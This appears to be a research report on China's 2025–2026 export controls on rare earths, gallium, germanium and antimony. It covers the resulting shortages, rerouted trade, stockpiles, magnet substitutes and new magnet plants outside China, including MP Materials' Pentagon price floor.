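Customs figures for magnets leave out those that arrive inside other goods. The United States imported about 452,000 electric cars in 2025, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*. If each car had one motor, with the 1 to 2 kilograms of magnets per motor that the paper gives, the cars contained 450 to 900 tonnes of magnets, about as much as the United States normally imports in one to two months. Most of the cars came from countries that buy their magnets from China. American consumers could therefore keep buying electric cars during a shortage that hurt American motor factories.

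### Dysprosium, terbium and the missing oxides

Evenett also reports that world exports of dysprosium metal rose almost fivefold after the truce, and that Japan received slightly more of it than usual. He concludes that the data do not support claims that China cut off Japanese buyers. But Reuters found that since April 2025 Japan had received 4% of the dysprosium it used to import, and Germany had received none.

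The two findings probably differ because Evenett's data cover metals but exclude oxides and other compounds. Even after the fivefold rise, world exports of dysprosium metal were only 11.6 tonnes in six months. Japan alone imported about 70 tonnes of dysprosium raw materials in the first half of 2025, judging by its finance ministry's figures. Reuters' finding is therefore the better guide to what magnet makers could buy.

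Japan's record purchases of finished magnets fit this explanation. Its own magnet makers were short of dysprosium, so motor factories may have bought more magnets from China instead. If so, the controls were moving magnet production from Japan to China. By July 2026, Chinese magnet exports to Japan were falling too.

American factories buy little raw dysprosium or terbium, and the United States imported only traces of either before the controls. The drop was in other compounds and metals, with Chinese shipments to the United States falling to 56 tonnes between May 2025 and February 2026, from 792 tonnes in the same months a year earlier, according to Silverado (2026), an American think tank. Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026) reports that in November 2026 American rare earth imports were still almost 75% below their earlier level. That figure presumably leaves out magnet imports, which fell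 much less.

Export levels varied even among the controlled elements. In May 2026, China's worldwide exports of dysprosium were near their historical level, while terbium exports were below one tonne and yttrium exports were well below normal, according to Silverado's *China's Global Exports of Rare Earths* (2026).

### The plants that stopped

Carmakers felt the shortage first because some manufacturers kept only about a week's stock of magnets. Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan in late May 2025 and did not fully resume for about three weeks. Carmakers in India cut output. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said a lack of magnets had closed the company's Chicago plant for a week in May. Banin and colleagues describe production halts in Europe's car industry when stocks ran critically low.

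These stoppages were short mainly because China started approving licences again. The magnet shortage was severe for about two months, and a factory with eight weeks of stock could have kept running. Plain NdFeB magnets never needed a licence, and China later exempted many finished components. Carmakers also had a strong incentive to outbid other buyers.

When China announced wider controls that October, European carmakers doubled or tripled their orders from a German magnet producer. China approved only half of European licence applications that month, according to the EU's trade commissioner, but about three-quarters by early December. It then began to issue general licences, which favoured buyers with a record of purchases that a young robot company would not have had.

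Some of the damage was lost revenue rather than closed plants. A US official told Reuters that one large American company, with both defence and civilian businesses, was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it could not get an export licence. The White House had to intervene with Beijing to secure the approvals.

### Shortages in chips, turbines and weapons

The yttrium shortage was the longest and deepest. China exported 333 tonnes of yttrium products to the United States in the eight months before the April 2025 controls and 17 tonnes in the eight months after, a fall of 95%. Lampert, Chen and colleagues at Reuters interviewed people across the industry in February 2026 and found two North American coating firms that had temporarily stopped production. One was turning away small and foreign customers to supply engine makers. A third firm had run out of yttrium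 oxide and stopped selling products that contain it.

The shortage had not yet reduced the output of jet engines or chips. Coating firms absorbed the first losses and protected their biggest customers. Yttrium oxide shipments to the United States began to recover in March, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. Shipments of yttrium carbonate, from which refiners make the oxide, had not recovered by April. Smith (2026) reported in *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector* that yttrium exports rose again in July.

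Chipmakers were worried about the yttrium shortage too. One industry source rated its severity "9 out of 10" in late 2025, according to DZRH's *A new rare earth crisis is brewing as yttrium shortages spread*. Richard Thurston, who runs Great Lakes Semiconductor, expected longer production times, higher costs and less efficient equipment, but no immediate shutdowns. That fits with how yttria coatings in etching machines wear away gradually. Mitsubishi Heavy, a major gas turbine maker, said at the time that its turbine business had no problems.

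Restrictions on scandium affected a narrower group of chips. American manufacturers use it in components for 5G phones and base stations, and in early 2026 several were waiting for licences. Dylan Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Lampert and colleagues that the United States produced no scandium and that stocks would probably last months rather than years. One US official offered the theory that China was deliberately targeting the chip industry, because applicants must name their end users and some of the delayed firms had previously bought through third countries. MOFCOM did not comment.

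China bans sales for American military use, and from January 2027 Washington will bar its defence contractors from using Chinese rare earth magnets. *US faces new pressure to build weapons without China's rare earth magnets* (Tang, Funk and Ngowi, 2026) describes contractors under orders to speed up production of missiles and interceptors as the war in the Middle East uses up stocks. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* casts doubt on whether they can meet the January deadline without much more non-Chinese supply. If missile production falls short in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to China's export ban and how much to America's purchasing rules.

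### AI data centres and robots

None of these accounts of the shortages includes an AI data centre that opened late for lack of rare earths, gallium or germanium. This is only weak evidence that there were no such delays, because companies seldom explain their delays in public, but the quantities make it believable. At 8.5 tonnes of magnets per data centre, even the 46 tonnes that reached the United States in May 2025 would have been enough for five. Many drives and fans also arrive from Asia with the magnets already inside.

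Tesla's Optimus remains the clearest case of a robot delayed by the controls. Factories built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so there was little robot production for a shortage to disrupt. Even at 4.5 kilograms of magnets each, those robots would have needed only 72 tonnes. Car plants are a better guide to how a shortage would affect robot factories once they make millions of machines.

### Forecasts set against the outcome

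Two weeks before China banned gallium and germanium exports to the United States in December 2024, the USGS published a forecast of a ban's effects. In *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues (2024) modelled cuts of different sizes in China's net exports of each metal and estimated how much American GDP would fall, industry by industry.

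| China's net exports cut off completely | Estimated fall in US GDP | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $3.1 billion | $1.7–8.2 billion |
| Germanium | $0.4 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Both | $3.4 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

The central estimate is that losing both gallium and germanium would reduce American GDP by about 0.01%, a loss too small to detect in the national accounts, even afterwards. The price forecasts are easier to check. The model predicted that a total ban would raise gallium prices by more than 150% and germanium prices by 26%, according to Metal Tech News (2024).

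China's measures were milder than a total ban, because it kept selling to other countries under licence and suspended its ban on exports to the United States after eleven months. Yet germanium eventually cost almost three times as much in Europe as in China, and gallium five times as much. These gaps don't show how much prices rose over time, and strong demand also pushed prices up. Still, the model seems to have badly underestimated how scarce germanium would become. Its GDP estimate isn't necessarily far too low, since American germanium imports were worth just $66 million in 2025 and doubling their price would add only another $66 million. The estimate would be too low if buyers could not get the metal at any price.

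Estimates for rare earths are much larger. *Global implications of export controls on rare earths*, an ECB paper, puts the loss of American output at 0.3% to 0.6%, with car and electronics makers hit hardest. The IMF working paper's estimate is higher, at 1.5%. According to the ECB paper, its results are sensitive to how severe the cut is and how easily firms can replace rare earths.

The spring of 2025 provides a rough test of the IMF figures. Bogmans and colleagues found that losing 80% of rare earths and magnets would reduce American vehicle output by 9%, and in May 2025 the US supply of Chinese magnets fell by more than 90%. American factories make about 10 million vehicles a year, so two months at 9% below normal would mean 150,000 fewer vehicles. Closing one Ford plant for a week reduces output by several thousand. Other plants may have slowed down without announcing it, but the total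 loss was probably well below 150,000. The most likely reason is that manufacturers had stocks of magnets, which would not have lasted a year.

### What a longer cut would change

Suppose that a factory uses magnets in a fixed proportion to its output. If a share c of its supply disappears for T months, and it starts with enough stock for S months, it loses

c × T − S

months of output, or none if the result is negative. A 75% cut for two months, with one month of stock, costs it half a month. The same cut for a year costs eight months, so a cut six times as long does sixteen times the damage. With six weeks of stock, the two-month cut would have done no damage at all. Small losses in 2025 are therefore quite compatible with very large ones in a longer embargo.

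Partial supply also lets buyers give up the least important uses first. When the coating firms ran short of yttrium, they dropped small customers and kept the engine makers supplied. If supply fell by 95% for years, they would run out of small customers to drop and have to cut off engine makers too. Under a licence system, officials can also approve shipments just as a stoppage becomes politically damaging, as they did for the American company that the White House helped. Outsiders therefore see only the harm Beijing was willing to cause, which may be far less than it could cause.

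The 2025 experience could also overstate the harm a full cutoff would do in its later years. Firms that expect the next round of talks to restore supply will build up stocks and wait, because redesigning a motor is expensive and the new design may be worse. If they knew supply was gone for good, they would start redesigning at once, and governments would reserve the remaining magnets for the uses they cared about most.

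American magnet imports already show some of this flexibility. Direct shipments from China fell by 22% in the year to April 2026, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. That shortfall equals 2.6 months of normal supply. If each motor required a fixed quantity of magnets and motor makers held a month of stock, they would have lost more than six weeks of output. The reported stoppages are much smaller, so firms must have found magnets elsewhere, bought finished motors or managed with less. All three are easier while China still supplies most of the world.

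## Substitutes, stockpiles and rerouted trade

American buyers seem to have been getting gallium, germanium and antimony through other countries within months of China's December 2024 ban on exporting them to the United States. A stockpile helps even sooner, but only if someone filled it before the shortage. Redesigning a product to use less of a material often takes a year or more.

### Antimony through Thailand and Mexico

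The best evidence of rerouting concerns antimony. From December 2024 to April 2025, the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, about as much as in the previous three years combined, according to a Reuters investigation published by BNN Bloomberg, *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China’s export ban* (2025). Neither country mines much antimony, and each has only one smelter. Mexico's reopened only in April 2025. Yet both countries had become top-three destinations for Chinese antimony, after ranking outside the top ten in 2023.

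Thai Unipet, a subsidiary of the Chinese producer Youngsun Chemicals, accounts for much of the Thai trade. It shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The buyer was a Texas firm that used to get most of its antimony trioxide from Youngsun. Thailand mines so little antimony that China is the most likely source of the metal, but shipping records don't necessarily show its origin and so don't prove this.

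Gallium is easier to hide because 200 kilograms of it takes up only about 34 litres, the volume of a small suitcase. Levi Parker, who runs the American firm Gallant Metals, told Reuters that he gets about that much from China each month. Agents buy it from producers, and a shipping company sends it through another Asian country in packages labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. Parker wanted 500 kilograms a month, but bigger shipments risked drawing attention.

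There is little data on germanium beyond the import totals. BNN Bloomberg reports that American imports of all three metals in 2025 were on track to match or exceed pre-ban levels, but at higher prices. The ban therefore seems to have raised prices for American buyers without cutting their supply much. American law allows these purchases, so the legal risk falls mainly on the sellers.

Chinese courts have begun to punish smugglers. In December 2025 a Shenzhen court sentenced the leader of an antimony smuggling ring to 12 years in prison and convicted 26 others, according to Caixin's *China Jails Critical Mineral Smugglers for Up to 12 years* (2025). The ring had smuggled more than 166 tonnes of ingots, of which customs officers seized 96. ThePrint reports that the leader, Wang Wubin, worked with smugglers abroad and used false declarations in February and March 2025. The case doesn't show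 that any of the roughly 70 tonnes not seized reached the United States. China's own customs data include the thousands of tonnes it shipped to Thailand and Mexico, so most of the rerouted antimony probably left China openly, under licences for buyers in those two countries.

Prosecutors in Yingkou, a port in north-east China, charged a listed maker of furnace linings with exporting 1,243.55 tonnes of flake graphite without licences, according to the legal commentary *濮耐股份走私国家禁止进出口货物案刑事风险与合规启示*. Staff allegedly declared it under the customs code for a powdered graphite that needs no licence. All the graphite went to the company's foreign subsidiaries, which needed it to make bricks. The first shipment left in November 2023, and the arrests began in May 2025.

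China's extraterritorial rule of October 2025 would have closed part of this gap for rare earths by requiring licences for re-exports and helping MOFCOM trace the materials. Blocking rerouted trade was probably one of several aims. 贾, 蒋 and colleagues (2025), in *中国出口管制新规要点解析*, interpret the October package as both a response to recent American restrictions and a further step in completing China's control system. NKK's *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025) treats that year's controls mainly as a tool in the tariff war. The rule did not cover antimony or gallium. The 2024 notice had already made foreign re-exporters of those metals liable, but the trade continued.

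Rerouting works only while China keeps selling to other countries. The April 2025 licensing requirements for heavy rare earths applied to every destination, and third countries did not make up for the collapse in Chinese yttrium shipments to the United States. In a worldwide embargo, those countries could pass on only their own stocks and smuggled material, which might include enough gallium for a radar maker but not enough graphite for a battery factory.

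### What governments have stored

The US government can use its National Defense Stockpile only in war or a declared national emergency. The stockpile's value fell from nearly $24 billion in 1990, in today's money, to $1.3 billion in March 2023, according to CFR's *The Stockpile Gap*. That year the Congressional Research Service looked at a scenario with one year of war and three years of rebuilding stocks. It found that the stockpile would cover less than half of the military's needs, under 10% of the shortfall in essential civilian supplies, and 6% of the total shortfall. The stockpile is also mostly raw materials, some of which American industry can't process quickly.

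Project Vault, which President Trump announced in February 2026, is meant for civilian manufacturers. EXIM's *What is Project Vault and the U.S. Strategic Critical Minerals Reserve?* describes a public-private partnership with a loan of up to $10 billion from the government's Export-Import Bank. Private investors are adding about $2 billion. Manufacturers pay a commitment fee, much like an insurance premium, and commodity traders buy the materials for them. Each firm can normally withdraw a set amount a year if it pays to replace the material at a price agreed beforehand, and it can withdraw more in an emergency.

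The reserve is still at an early stage. In September 2026 the trading firms Glencore and Mercuria committed $1 billion to find and store minerals (Baskaran, 2026, *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution*). In mid-October the programme's chairman expected to announce loans of several hundred million dollars, perhaps $1 billion, to the first dozen or so manufacturers (金融界, 2026, *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步*). On 30 September the Pentagon set up a separate programme, FORTRESS America, to store minerals, fuel and munitions on American soil (Lin, 2026, *'On par with what the DoD pursued during the Cold War'*).

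Japan has held public stocks of rare metals since the 1980s. It usually aims to hold enough for 60 days of domestic demand, and about 180 days for the riskiest metals, but it doesn't publish how many tonnes of each it has. The European Commission announced plans for joint stockpiling only in December 2025, beginning with a pilot. IEP Bocconi's *The Case for Setting Up an EU Critical Minerals Stockpile* proposes buying when Chinese firms flood the market and selling at a profit when Beijing tightens supply. *A Multilateral Commercial Stockpile for Critical Minerals* (2025), a working paper from the Hoover Institution, proposes that the United States and its allies hold at least 12 months of peacetime demand.

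Storing these materials costs little. The IEA estimates that countries outside the dominant supplier could stockpile 11 high-risk materials for a net cost of less than $900 million a year. This figure includes interest, storage, losses and any discount on resale, but leaves out most of the purchase price because the owner can sell the stock again. The IEA's *2025 was the year when the risks of highly concentrated critical minerals* puts the operating cost of stockpiling six months of exposed imports for all IEA member countries at about $800,000 for gallium and almost $90 million for magnets.

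The IMF working paper's simulation implies a first-year loss of roughly $450 billion for the United States alone. If stocks prevented half of that loss, they would be worth spending $900 million a year on as long as the yearly chance of such a severe cut-off was above one in 250. But the IEA's cost estimates for individual materials use data from 2024, before the April 2025 controls drove up heavy rare earth prices. A reserve that bought dysprosium at the recent European price, which was five times the Chinese price, could lose up to four-fifths of its money if China lifted its controls.

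Buying during a shortage also makes the shortage worse. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American defence contractors, warned that Project Vault, the US mineral reserve, could compete with its members for scarce metals, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026). The Export-Import Bank rejects this and calls the reserve a "shock absorber". Morandi and Miller blame uncoordinated national stockpiling for part of the recent rise in cobalt and palladium prices.

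Much of the material may also have to come from China. The Deep Dive's *US Launches $12 Billion Critical Mineral Stockpile Plan, Initially Sourcing from China* reports that Project Vault can buy from any country at first, and there are few sellers of heavy rare earths outside China. Beijing could refuse export licences for material going into a reserve.

The IEA recommends that companies store magnets and battery graphite, because each buyer needs its own specification. Governments can store oxides more easily, as long as domestic plants can process them. A robot company can't stockpile magnets for its joints until it has settled the joints' design.

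### How growth shrinks a reserve

Lin cites an estimate that the United States needed about 48,000 tonnes of NdFeB magnets in 2025, of which domestic sources supplied 300 tonnes. The estimated demand is seven times the country's normal imports of loose magnets from China, so it presumably includes magnets inside imported motors and finished goods.

A 24,000-tonne magnet reserve would last six months with demand at 4,000 tonnes a month. At $50 per kilogram, the magnets would cost $1.2 billion, a tenth of Project Vault's budget, but they would equal more than a year and a half of all production outside China.

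If demand doubles every year, the cover in years is

log₂(1 + ln 2 × S ÷ D),

where S is the stock and D is the yearly rate of demand when the supply stops. The table shows what happens if the reserve stays at 24,000 tonnes.

| When supply stops | Yearly demand at that time | Cover if demand then stays level | Cover if demand keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 48,000 t | 6 months | 5.2 months |
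| After one year | 96,000 t | 3 months | 2.8 months |
| After two years | 192,000 t | 1.5 months | 1.4 months |
| After three years | 384,000 t | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |

Growth reduces a reserve's cover mainly before an embargo, as the economy outgrows a fixed stock of magnets. Growth during the embargo does little harm. To keep six months of cover, the government would have to double the reserve every year, which means buying 41% more magnets each year than the country uses. If the economy weren't growing, the government would only have to fill the reserve once.

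A government could stretch the reserve by rationing it. If cars and appliances got none, 24,000 tonnes would be enough for 5 to 12 million humanoid robots, each using 2 to 4.5 kilograms. Total magnet demand would also take some time to start doubling, because robots account for so little of it today.

### Other magnets and other motors

The table compares the main ways to build motors without the magnets that China controls. The redesign times are rough estimates for ordinary engineering teams and include testing.

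| Option | What the product loses | Readiness in 2026 | Time to redesign a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| NdFeB without dysprosium or terbium | Heat resistance | Mass production | Months to two years |
| Ferrite magnets | About nine-tenths of the energy product; a heavier motor | Mass production | One to three years |
| Iron nitride magnets | Resistance to demagnetisation | Early commercial production | Several years |
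| Motors without magnets | Some efficiency and compactness | Mass production for cars and industry | Two to four years for a new car motor |
| Recycled NdFeB | Little or nothing if well made | Small-scale production | Months, to approve the new supplier |

Leaving out dysprosium makes a magnet slightly stronger when it is cool, because dysprosium's magnetism opposes the iron's, but easier to demagnetise when it is hot. A magnet's coercivity, its resistance to demagnetisation, falls by roughly 0.6% of its room-temperature value for each degree of warming. Smaller grains increase coercivity, and in 2016 Honda began selling a hybrid car whose drive motor used fine-grained magnets from Daido Steel that contained no heavy rare earths. In ordinary magnets, grain boundary diffusion reduces the amount of dysprosium but doesn't remove the need for it.

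A robot maker could also fit plain magnets of the same shape and limit the torque in software. At 80% of the torque, a motor's coils give off 64% of the heat. The robot would lift less or work more slowly, but it would need no new joints, and the change could take months rather than years. This would help under China's present controls, which exempt plain magnets, but not under a ban on all magnets. Samarium-cobalt magnets resist heat without dysprosium, but samarium is also on the control list.

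New alloys can take a long time to reach cars. In 2018, Toyota announced a heat-resistant magnet with no heavy rare earths, in which cheap lanthanum and cerium replaced up to half of the neodymium. It hoped to use the magnet in power steering in the early 2020s and in drive motors within ten years.

Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, only iron oxide and a common metal such as strontium. Engineers compare magnets by their energy product, which measures how much magnetic energy a given volume can supply to the gap in which a motor's force arises. Its ideal maximum is

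Bᵣ² ÷ 4μ₀,

where Bᵣ is the magnetisation left when no outside field acts on the magnet, in tesla, and μ₀ is a physical constant. A good NdFeB magnet has a Bᵣ of about 1.4 tesla, which gives 390 kilojoules per cubic metre. A ferrite has about 0.4 tesla, which gives 32, or one-twelfth.

Supplying the same energy therefore takes twelve times the volume of ferrite. Ferrite is a third less dense, so the magnets would weigh eight times as much. If magnets make up 5% of a motor's weight, the whole motor becomes 35% heavier, close to Alden's estimate for robots. If they make up 40%, it becomes almost four times as heavy, near the crosscurrents28 figure for size. The two estimates may be for different motors. China also makes most of the world's ferrite magnets, though other countries could expand ferrite production much more easily than they could refine dysprosium.

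Iron nitride could in theory make stronger magnets than NdFeB, using only iron and nitrogen. But the compound breaks down at little more than 200 °C, so manufacturers can't sinter it into a solid block. A bonded magnet that is 65% powder by volume has 65% of the remanence (Bᵣ) of a fully dense one and only 42% of its energy product. Present versions also demagnetise easily. Niron Magnetics, an American company, began building a plant in Minnesota in 2025 with a planned capacity of 1,500 tonnes a year, about 3% of American magnet demand.

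Other motors replace the rotor's permanent magnets with electromagnets or induced currents. BMW and Renault sell electric cars with electromagnets in the rotor, and Tesla's first mass-produced cars had induction motors. These designs waste some power as heat in the rotor, but the loss is tolerable in a car.

Motors without permanent magnets make sense for cars, wind turbines and factory machines. They suit robots much less well, and make very little sense for a robot's fingers, because electromagnets scale down badly. A permanent magnet half the size gives the same field at its surface, but a coil half the size needs twice the current density to produce that field. This quadruples the heat in each cubic centimetre of wire and doubles the heat that each square centimetre of surface must shed.

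Each car model that changes to a wound-rotor motor could still help robot makers by freeing heavy rare earths. A carmaker that already builds such motors could expand production sooner than a new entrant could develop one.

### Recycling in a growing economy

Recyclers can use hydrogen to crumble old magnets into a powder that factories can press and sinter again, which avoids solvent extraction. Companies in the United States, Britain and Germany use such methods, but on a small scale. The IEA expects average recycling rates across the main energy minerals to rise only from about 10% today to nearly 20% by 2040, although it expects rare earth magnet recycling to benefit as early electric cars and wind turbines wear out.

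Recycling can meet a smaller share of demand when demand grows quickly. If products last ten years and demand doubles every ten years, recycling worn-out products could supply at most half of current demand. If demand doubles every year, it could supply at most about 0.1%, because demand was 1,024 times smaller when those products were made. Factory waste grows with production, and cutting magnets to shape creates a lot of it, but most of this waste is in China because most of the factories are there.

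A government could recycle products for their magnets before they wore out. A million electric cars contain about 1,400 tonnes of magnets, enough for 300,000 to 700,000 humanoid robots. Each car could be recycled only once, and the government would still need factories to turn the recovered powder into new magnets.

### AI-aided searches for new magnets

AI has already helped researchers find candidate materials. In 2025 a group at the University of New Hampshire used AI to extract data on 67,573 magnetic materials from scientific papers, then used models to identify 25 compounds not previously recognised as staying magnetic at high temperature. These predictions cover only one of the properties a permanent magnet needs. Iron, for example, also stays magnetic when very hot, but it makes a poor permanent magnet because an opposing field easily reverses its magnetisation.

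In 2024 the British company Materials Nexus announced MagNex, a rare-earth-free magnet alloy that its AI had helped to design in three months. Researchers in Sheffield made samples of it. The company emphasised lower costs and carbon emissions rather than magnetic strength, so it is hard to say which NdFeB magnets MagNex could replace.

Calculations on a perfect crystal can predict how strongly a compound could be magnetised, but coercivity also depends on the size of the grains and what lies between them. Engineers control both through milling and heat treatment, which they have to test on real samples. With a good enough compound, this can take only a few years. Researchers in Japan and the United States announced NdFeB magnets in 1983, and manufacturers were selling them by the mid-1980s.

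## Building rare earth and magnet plants outside China

Until a new alloy is ready, a country that wants to make magnets without China has to build its own refineries and magnet factories. Private investors have built very few, and most of the plants now under construction in the United States, Europe and Australia depend on government money. Together, these plants will separate far more neodymium than their owners can turn into magnets.

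### Why private investors stayed away

The IEA finds that critical mineral refineries cost 20% to over 150% more to build outside the dominant supplier country, because equipment and construction are more expensive. They also cost about 50% more to run, mainly because of higher feedstock and energy prices.

Suppose a Chinese refiner spends $40 on running costs for each kilogram of NdPr and needs another $10 to recover its investment, so it breaks even at $50. A newcomer with 50% higher running costs and twice the capital cost needs $60 plus $20, or $80. At the average 2025 price of $69, the Chinese refiner makes $19 a kilogram and the newcomer loses $11. These costs are illustrative but of the right order. *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025) puts MP Materials' production cost at $50 to $60 a kilogram, even though MP has its own rich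 mine next to the refinery. The company hopes to reach $40 at full capacity.

The price varies by more than the cost gap. According to Argus Media's *MP ups NdPr oxide and REO output in 3Q*, MP received $47 a kilogram in the third quarter of 2024. It expected about $100 in the last quarter of 2026. A new producer that needed $80 would have looked unprofitable in 2024 and very profitable two years later. But a plant takes more than two years to build, and the price can fall again before it opens, as happened with Molycorp.

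Developers also have trouble finding customers in time. IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront of the energy* says that a developer must commit most of the money before it has any revenue, while buyers want to see a working plant before they sign long contracts. Some equipment also takes several years to arrive, including stainless steel separation cells, casters for the alloy flakes and the presses that align a magnet's grains. The patents on grain boundary diffusion and the shortage of machines for it mainly affect heat-resistant magnets, which a buyer cut off by China would be short of.

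Jim Litinsky, who runs MP Materials, said that most of the competing projects then seeking investors "simply will not work at virtually any price", according to Kitco's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025). He has an interest in discouraging investors from backing his competitors, but the cost figures support a weaker claim, that most projects will not work at Chinese prices.

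The IEA estimates that meeting all demand for magnet rare earths outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, nearly half of it in refining and a third in magnet making. Governments of advanced economies committed around $65 billion to critical minerals of all kinds in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, but they have paid out considerably less.

### The Pentagon's price floor

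The largest American commitment to rare earths came on 10 July 2025, when MP Materials (2025) announced that the Pentagon had agreed to buy $400 million of its preferred shares, convertible into common stock. Together with a warrant to buy more stock, these shares would give the Pentagon 15% of the company and make it the largest shareholder. The Pentagon also promised a $150 million loan for separating heavy rare earths, and guaranteed that military or commercial customers would buy every magnet from a new factory, called 10X, for ten years. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs committed $1 billion in loans to build the factory.

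The other part of the deal was a ten-year price floor of $110 per kilogram of NdPr. It works as a contract for difference:

payment per kilogram = $110 − market price, or nothing if the market price is above $110.

When the market price of NdPr is $70 a kilogram, the Pentagon pays MP $40 a kilogram. The payment on 1,000 tonnes, about what MP sells in a quarter, is $40 million. The contract also covers NdPr that MP stockpiles or uses in its own magnets, so MP can collect the payment without finding a buyer.

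Actual payments have been close to this example. For the first quarter of 2026, MP Materials (2026) reported $42.3 million of income from the floor and sales of 1,006 tonnes, or about $42 a kilogram sold. Its mining and refining division had adjusted earnings of $36.7 million before interest, tax and depreciation, so it would have lost money without the floor.

By the autumn, the market price covered most of the price floor. *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit* (Lazenby, 2026) reported an unexpected profit for the third quarter. *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) explains part of it. MP sold more NdPr at better prices, but it also made a one-off sale from its stockpile. The company expects the floor to add only about $8 a kilogram while NdPr sells for $100. The formula gives $10, and the mix of products presumably accounts for the difference.

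The floor could become expensive if prices collapsed again. If MP sold at $51 a kilogram, its average in 2024, and produced 6,500 tonnes a year, roughly what its planned expansion would allow, the Pentagon would pay about $380 million a year. Over ten years that would be $3.8 billion, less than 1% of the first-year loss that the IMF working paper's simulation implies for a severe cut-off. In good years the Pentagon gets some money back. According to Kannan and colleagues, it receives the first $30 million of MP's earnings above $140 million a year and half of anything above $170 million.

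The price floor has two weaknesses as protection against China. It covers neodymium and praseodymium but not dysprosium and terbium, the only two of the four that need a Chinese export licence. It also ends after ten years, so a government that wanted to ruin MP could wait until then. MP itself lists the risks that Congress might not provide the money and that a court might find the Pentagon had no authority to make the deal.

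### Who can compete with a guaranteed price

Kannan and colleagues argue that a price floor for a single company is a barrier to other producers. Suppose MP and a rival each produce NdPr for $60 a kilogram and the market price is $60. The rival makes no profit, while MP makes $50 a kilogram through the price floor. MP can match any Chinese offer and still outbid the rival for engineers, equipment and ore. The contract requires MP to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to get a good price, because a seller with a guaranteed income has less reason to bargain.

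State ownership also creates a conflict of interest. The Pentagon is now MP's shareholder, lender and guaranteed customer, so it has a financial interest in one of the suppliers it chooses among.

Washington's deal with MP has probably shut out few good projects so far. MP runs the only rare earth mine in the United States, and Kannan and colleagues note that its competitors publicly supported the deal, hoping for similar treatment. Some got it within seven months, as Washington offered large loans to two other magnet companies, Vulcan Elements and USA Rare Earth. Firms without government backing are most at risk. A price floor open to any qualified producer through competitive tender, as the IEA recommends, would disadvantage them less.

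### The main projects in late 2026

The table lists the main projects. MP Materials and Lynas are public companies that report their output every quarter. Vulcan, eVAC and Noveon are private and do not have to publish theirs, so the capacities listed for them are targets they announced, mostly in 2025.

| Company and site | Product | Planned capacity, tonnes a year | Output or start date | Main public support |
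|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, California | NdPr oxide | About 6,500 | 1,018 t in the third quarter of 2026 | Price floor, $400 million for shares |
| MP Materials, California | Dysprosium and terbium | 200 | Commercial scale due by the end of 2026 | $150 million loan |
| MP Materials, Independence and 10X | Magnets | 10,000 | First sales due by the end of 2026; 10X in late 2028 | Guaranteed sale of 10X's output |
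| Lynas, Australia and Malaysia | NdPr oxide; some dysprosium and terbium | About 10,500 of NdPr | About 6,500 t of NdPr in the year to June 2025; first dysprosium in May 2025 | Japanese investment, $96 million of US purchases |
| Vulcan Elements, North Carolina | Magnets | 10,000 | Pilot plant since 2025; large plant announced in November 2025 | $620 million loan, $50 million from the Commerce Department |
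| USA Rare Earth, Oklahoma | Magnets | 4,800, with plans for more | First line due in 2026 | $1.6 billion package proposed in January 2026 |
| eVAC, South Carolina | Magnets | About 2,000 | Opened in November 2025 | $94 million from the Pentagon, tax credit |
| Noveon, Texas | Magnets, partly from recycled material | 2,000 | In production by 2025 | $29 million from the Pentagon |
| Neo, Estonia | Magnets | 2,000, expandable to 5,000 | Opened in September 2025 | EU grant of under €20 million |
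| Solvay, France | Magnet rare earth oxides | Target of 30% of European demand by 2030 | New line opened in April 2025 | – |
| Iluka, Western Australia | Light and heavy oxides | 17,500, with about 750 of dysprosium and terbium | Due in 2027 | A$1.65 billion loan |
| Japanese makers, including Shin-Etsu, Proterial and TDK | Magnets | Existing plants | Roughly 12,500 t in 2024 | – |
| JS Link of South Korea, in Malaysia | Magnets | 3,000 | Preliminary agreement with Lynas in July 2025 | – |

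The new American and Estonian factories would together make about 31,000 tonnes of magnets a year, twice what all countries other than China make now. Very little of that capacity has produced anything yet. The United States used over 16,000 tonnes of NdFeB magnets in 2020, counting those inside imported goods, and an estimated 48,000 tonnes in 2025.

MP is the easiest company to check against its own forecasts. In November 2025 it expected to make commercial magnets in Texas by the end of that year and to commission its heavy rare earth plant in mid-2026. A year later, Griffin reports, its magnets had only just passed customers' tests, and General Motors was due to receive the first ones before the end of 2026. The first heavy rare earth circuits were running, but not at commercial scale. MP expects magnet sales to stay modest until the second half of 2027, when production for Apple should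 start to contribute. MP says its two magnet factories would together make 10,000 tonnes a year, including 7,000 at 10X. The Center on Global Energy Policy attributes all 10,000 tonnes to 10X.

NdPr production has gone better. MP made 41% more in the third quarter than a year earlier. It averaged about 340 tonnes a month, and for parts of the quarter it ran at over 450. According to Kannan and colleagues, 10,000 tonnes of magnets need less than 4,000 tonnes of NdPr oxide, so MP already refines enough for all the magnets it plans to make.

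Dysprosium is the harder part of the plan. Kannan and colleagues calculate that MP's own ore would yield less than 20 tonnes of it a year, even after the mine expands, because dysprosium makes up 0.03% of the rare earths there. MP is aiming for 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium. Alden estimates that magnets for robots need 17.5 grams per kilogram, and at that rate 10,000 tonnes of magnets would need 175 tonnes. MP therefore has to buy most of its heavy rare earth feedstock or recover it from old magnets, and more than 99% of the clay mining that supplies these elements is in China and Myanmar. Even so, in the third quarter MP sold part of its stockpile of material rich in heavy rare earths to a customer that does not make magnets, and kept several hundred tonnes.

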